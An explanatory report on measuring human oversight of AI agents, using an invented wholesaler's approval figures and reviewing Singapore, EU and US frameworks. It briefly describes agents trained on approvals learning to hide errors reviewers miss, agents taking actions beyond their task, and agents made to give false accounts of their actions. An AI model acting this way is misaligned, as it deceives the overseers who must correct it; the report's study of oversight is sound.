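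A team judged on having few rejections can let requests expire instead of rejecting them. If the wholesaler's reviewers had let their 49 rejected requests expire, the rejection rate would have been zero and the expiry rate would have risen from 4.9% to 7.7%. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that reviewers must be able to stop an action without penalty, because otherwise nobody will. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from the approval. At the wholesaler, that would rule out a sales manager approving refunds that keep their own customers happy.

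Training an agent on approvals could do more lasting damage, because the wrong proposals that reviewers miss count as successes. At the wholesaler, where the catch rate is 30%, about 93 wrong proposals (70%) would be labeled "good" and 40 "bad". The agent would learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and could keep making the rest. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simplified plans, training rewards the agent for producing them, and the next reviewer finds it even harder to see what is wrong. They haven't measured this loop. A company can avoid much of the risk by training on audited outcomes instead.

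Approval rules can go wrong in the same way. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could offer to allow them automatically in future. That would remove many pointless prompts. But if the user had approved the messages out of fatigue, the rule would allow later messages without review because of approvals given without much attention. At the wholesaler, someone should audit a sample of the past approvals before the software offers the rule.

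### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Turan's reviewer tires within a session, and a break might help. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower decline, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A clerk who has entered invoices by hand for years can recognize a suspicious one, but may lose some of that skill after two years of only approving an agent's work. A new colleague may never acquire it.

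The evidence is mixed in quality. The paper cites experienced programmers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, a very different task from checking invoices. It is a position paper and contains no new measurements of reviewers. A company could test the claim by giving reviewers the same kinds of planted errors every few months and comparing those who still do some of the work by hand with those who only approve actions.

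Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs that attention is waning. Most of them have an innocent explanation as well:

| Sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have learned the work |
| Reviews of complex requests take no longer than reviews of simple ones | The screen summarises complex requests well |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
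| Reviewers don't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The screen already shows the evidence |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | The planted errors are unusually hard |

Missed planted errors are the most direct of these signs, and the paper suggests using them to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The others are easier to collect and can show a company where to test.

The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to review agents' actions well.

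Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that an explanation can be wrong or can sway reviewers before they have formed a view. A better screen also can't prevent the fatigue of approving actions for eight hours. The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences relies on the same tired judgement. The point about training is weaker for an agent trained on verified outcomes, such as whether a supplier was owed the money.

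Measuring attention also means monitoring staff, which Mitchell and colleagues call a form of workplace surveillance. They warn that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews and that the measures are subject to Goodhart's law, but they leave open how to balance these risks. The wholesaler could report review times only for the whole team, delete individual records after a set period, and agree with staff in advance to offer help or rest before disciplining anyone over their figures.

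### The case for fewer approvals

If reviewers miss most errors, cost more than the agent and lose skill as they work, a company might do better to rely on automatic checks and use people to improve them. IDC expects businesses to move gradually in this direction, with staff designing and monitoring the process instead of checking each transaction. *Illusion of Control* argues that human oversight in finance is often illusory because people can't keep up with automated markets, citing cases such as the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices. This argument is weaker for supplier invoices, which can usually wait an hour for review.

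In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recommends putting human judgement where it changes the outcome. Pan adds that an approval step may still be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, but the company should be able to explain which risk the step controls.

The wholesaler could make approvals safer by reviewing fewer requests, even if reviewers' attention improved only slightly. Suppose it stops reviewing 800 routine requests, of which 13 are wrong. Reviewers would have caught about 4 of those errors. The other 892 decided requests contain about 120 errors, so a rise of just over three percentage points in the catch rate on them would make up for the 4 no longer caught. A rise is plausible, because errors would make up 13% of what reviewers see instead of 8%, and people miss fewer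 errors when errors are more common. But 40 planted tests a month are too few to detect a three-point change, so the wholesaler would need to pool many months of tests to know whether the catch rate had risen.

The one direct comparison found no such rise. In another group of 44 people in the study by Yan, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These users blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on all 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't show what would happen over a full working day. It does show that people can approve nearly half of the excessive actions even when an automatic check sends them every one.

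Reviewers who get too few requests can become less vigilant. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes this problem from the burden of checking too much, and notes that the two call for almost opposite responses. A reviewer who gets three requests a week may have forgotten how to check a bank account by the time a forged request arrives. If the wholesaler cuts its requests that far, it should have reviewers process some invoices themselves each week so that they still know what a normal one looks like.

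## What do regulators and standards ask organisations to measure?

Regulators generally expect companies to keep human oversight effective, but they rarely specify how to measure it. Singapore's guidelines for AI agents are an exception, because they name two indicators.

### Singapore's two indicators

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents. They are advice, not law. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The version published in May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends regular audits of human oversight and adds two ways to track it:

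- The "human override rate" is how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions. A low rate may mean that people are approving without checking.
- The response time is how long people take to review an action. A short time may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

IMDA uses "override" to mean an ordinary rejection or correction, not a control override. In the wholesaler's invented month, reviewers rejected 49 requests and changed 95. Those 144 requests are 8.5% of the 1,692 decided requests but only 1.4% of the 10,000 proposals, and IMDA doesn't specify which denominator to use. A reader couldn't tell from either percentage that the reviewers caught only 30% of planted errors, and IMDA's advice on oversight doesn't mention planted tests.

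When nobody can answer a request, IMDA recommends denying the action by default, whereas HiveMQ's default is to let it run.

### SAFR's four outcomes

SAFR, the framework that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published in July 2026, covers AI agents in finance. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. Software checks each proposed action against the institution's rules and assigns one of four outcomes, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) lists. The wholesaler's proposals would divide as follows:

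| Outcome | What happens | Wholesaler's proposals |
|---|---|---:|
| Auto-execute | The action runs | 8,100 |
| Observe | The action runs, with a flag for monitoring | 0 |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | 1,780 |
| Deny | The software blocks the action | 120 |

Observed actions count towards the automatic share, so a bank that moved half its automatic actions to "observe" would have the same automatic share as before.

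*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) quotes the SAFR paper's requirements for the record of each decision, which must include what the agent submitted, the authority it had, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and how long each stage took. A company could use these fields to calculate its escalation rate, count blocked attempts and find where requests are waiting. They wouldn't show whether a reviewer missed an error or whether the bank paid the right account. The SAFR paper also describes today's escalations as mere notifications, emails or dashboard flags. According to Boksic, whose company sells monitoring software, these have no deadline and leave no audit record, so a company that relies on them can't calculate an expiry rate.

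According to Fintech News Singapore, the agent can create a record before each action, or a gateway can produce the records by intercepting the agent's calls. The gateway is the better source for measurement because an attacker could make an agent give a false but consistent account of its actions, as the SAFR paper warns.

Financial firms don't have to adopt SAFR. Baker McKenzie notes that it sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate future ones. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS later shaped its supervision. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released free software that implements SAFR.

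MAS does set supervisory expectations in a separate document, its October 2026 guidelines on AI risk, which apply to all financial institutions. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* lists human oversight and monitoring among the controls that firms should review regularly. The requirements for such controls apply from October 7, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes an earlier draft, under which oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and firms should document interventions. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on more specific guidance for AI agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial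 sector*.

### The EU's AI Act and data-protection law

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on human oversight cover only high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Those duties would probably not apply to an agent that only pays supplier invoices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so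 the date in the current text may be later.

These articles require oversight but don't specify how to measure it. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act has no scale of autonomy and no measure of a deployed agent's reliability. A company could appoint a trained reviewer and keep every log, and still not know how many errors the reviewer misses.

Data-protection law deals more directly with approvals that are only a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Loan refusals proposed by an agent can therefore still count as solely automated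 if a clerk approves them all without reading them.

The guidelines set no minimum review time or rejection rate. A company could use records of changed decisions to help show that its reviewers had real authority, and planted tests to help show that they used it. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's regulator has published a note on agents and data protection, and that its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented.

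### American guidance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the difficulties of monitoring AI, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as AI 800-4, and it imposes no requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories. One of them, human factors, covers whether a system is transparent to people and of high quality, and the difficulties identified include capturing feedback loops between people and AI.

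Their open questions include how often to monitor, how to limit the burden on users, and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The first two are closely linked because more frequent tests take more of reviewers' time. At four minutes each, 40 planted tests a month would take the wholesaler's reviewers under three hours. Matching the frequency in the experiments by Becker and colleagues would require 593 tests a month, which would take about 40 hours.

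In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued SR 26-2, guidance for banks on managing the risks of models, such as those that calculate credit scores. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to Monitaur's *Governing generative and agentic AI under SR 26-2*. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and banks must choose suitable controls under their own risk management, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 regulates your models not your AI agents*. The guidance could therefore cover a credit-scoring model but not the agent that uses its scores. Hsu and colleagues say the exclusion has given banks flexibility but left a vacuum in supervisory expectations.

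### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose to fill that gap with the Agent Reliability Profile, a document in which a financial firm makes a testable claim about one agent. The firm states how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. To specify the actions, the firm marks each of twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, as permitted or prohibited. The wholesaler would have to permit its agent to move funds, but could prohibit it from changing access rights.

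The autonomy scale runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

For T2, the firm needs evidence that reviewers check the agent's proposed actions, not just a software setting that requires approval. This evidence includes decision times, changes, rejections, a sample of their reviews and the results of planted tests. If the log shows that reviewers approve reflexively, the agent is T3 even if the settings require approval.

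The wholesaler's agent couldn't be T2 as a whole, because it makes many payments automatically. But suppose the wholesaler gave its high-tier payments to a separate agent and claimed T2 for that one. The invented figures would give a mixed picture:

| Evidence | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times | 35% of approvals took under 15 seconds | Many reviewers didn't read the screen |
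| Changes | 11.8% of approvals | Some reviewers read closely |
| Rejections | 5.6% of decisions | Some reviewers are willing to refuse |
| Planted tests, all risk tiers | 12 of 40 caught | Reviewers miss most errors |

The draft has no formula for combining these results, so one assessor could accept T2 because of the changes and rejections, while another could choose T3 because of the missed errors.

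Even T3 may be too generous for an agent whose proposals people always approve without reading. A T3 agent relies on a person who can take over when it asks for help, and these people haven't shown that they could. Hsu and colleagues would measure how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

The Profile also records how strong the evidence is. Level 1 rests on the firm's own documents and settings, Level 2 on its own tests, and Level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. Each of the four parts of the claim gets a level, and the overall level is the lowest of them:

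*L* = min(*L*_autonomy, *L*_domain, *L*_actions, *L*_controls)

If an outside assessor had tested the wholesaler's payment limits but only a policy document supported the claim about human approval, the Profile would be Level 1 overall. Better evidence about the software would not raise that level while the evidence about the reviewers remained this weak.

The Profile is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. Its lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, but it has no official status and no firm has to use it. It contains no results from real deployments. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that the link between the measures and the T2 and T3 labels needs testing in the field. They also don't yet know whether planted tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

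The short period of validity is another difficulty. In the draft's two examples, a claim lasts one month, or less if the model or the controls change materially. One month of the wholesaler's planted tests only places the catch rate between 18% and 45%, so a firm with similar numbers would have to renew its claim long before it had a precise estimate.

### Should there be a minimum?

None of the provisions above sets a minimum catch rate, rejection rate or review time. IMDA recommends predefined alert thresholds, and Hsu and colleagues want firms to set minimum results before testing, but neither gives values for human review.

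Without a common minimum detection rate, a company can call any approval step effective oversight, even if its reviewers catch only 30% of planted errors, and an auditor has no agreed standard for disputing the claim. EU rules offer a precedent in airport security, where many screeners must take extra training if their detection rate falls too low.

But a minimum for the wrong measure could do harm. If a regulator required reviewers to reject at least 10% of requests, the wholesaler's reviewers would have to reject 170 of the 1,692 they decided, although by the wholesaler's estimate only about 133 were wrong. Even reviewers who identified every wrong request would have to reject about 37 sound ones to comply. If the regulator instead set a minimum review time, reviewers could meet it just by waiting.

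A minimum catch rate is more defensible if it is paired with a limit on false alarms, so that reviewers can't pass by rejecting everything. But a company could still pass by planting obvious errors, and chance would decide many close cases. If the minimum were 50% and a company ran 40 tests, a team with a true catch rate of 55% would fail about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 45% would pass about 32% of the time.

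It is therefore too early to set one number for all industries. Regulators could first require companies to report their catch rates, their false alarm rates, and the number and kinds of errors they planted, and to have someone independent choose some of the tests. Regulators could then compare the results with errors found in audits before setting a minimum.

A company can set its own limit sooner, as long as it does so before seeing the results. For example, the wholesaler could decide that every change to bank details will need a second reviewer if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted ones over six months.
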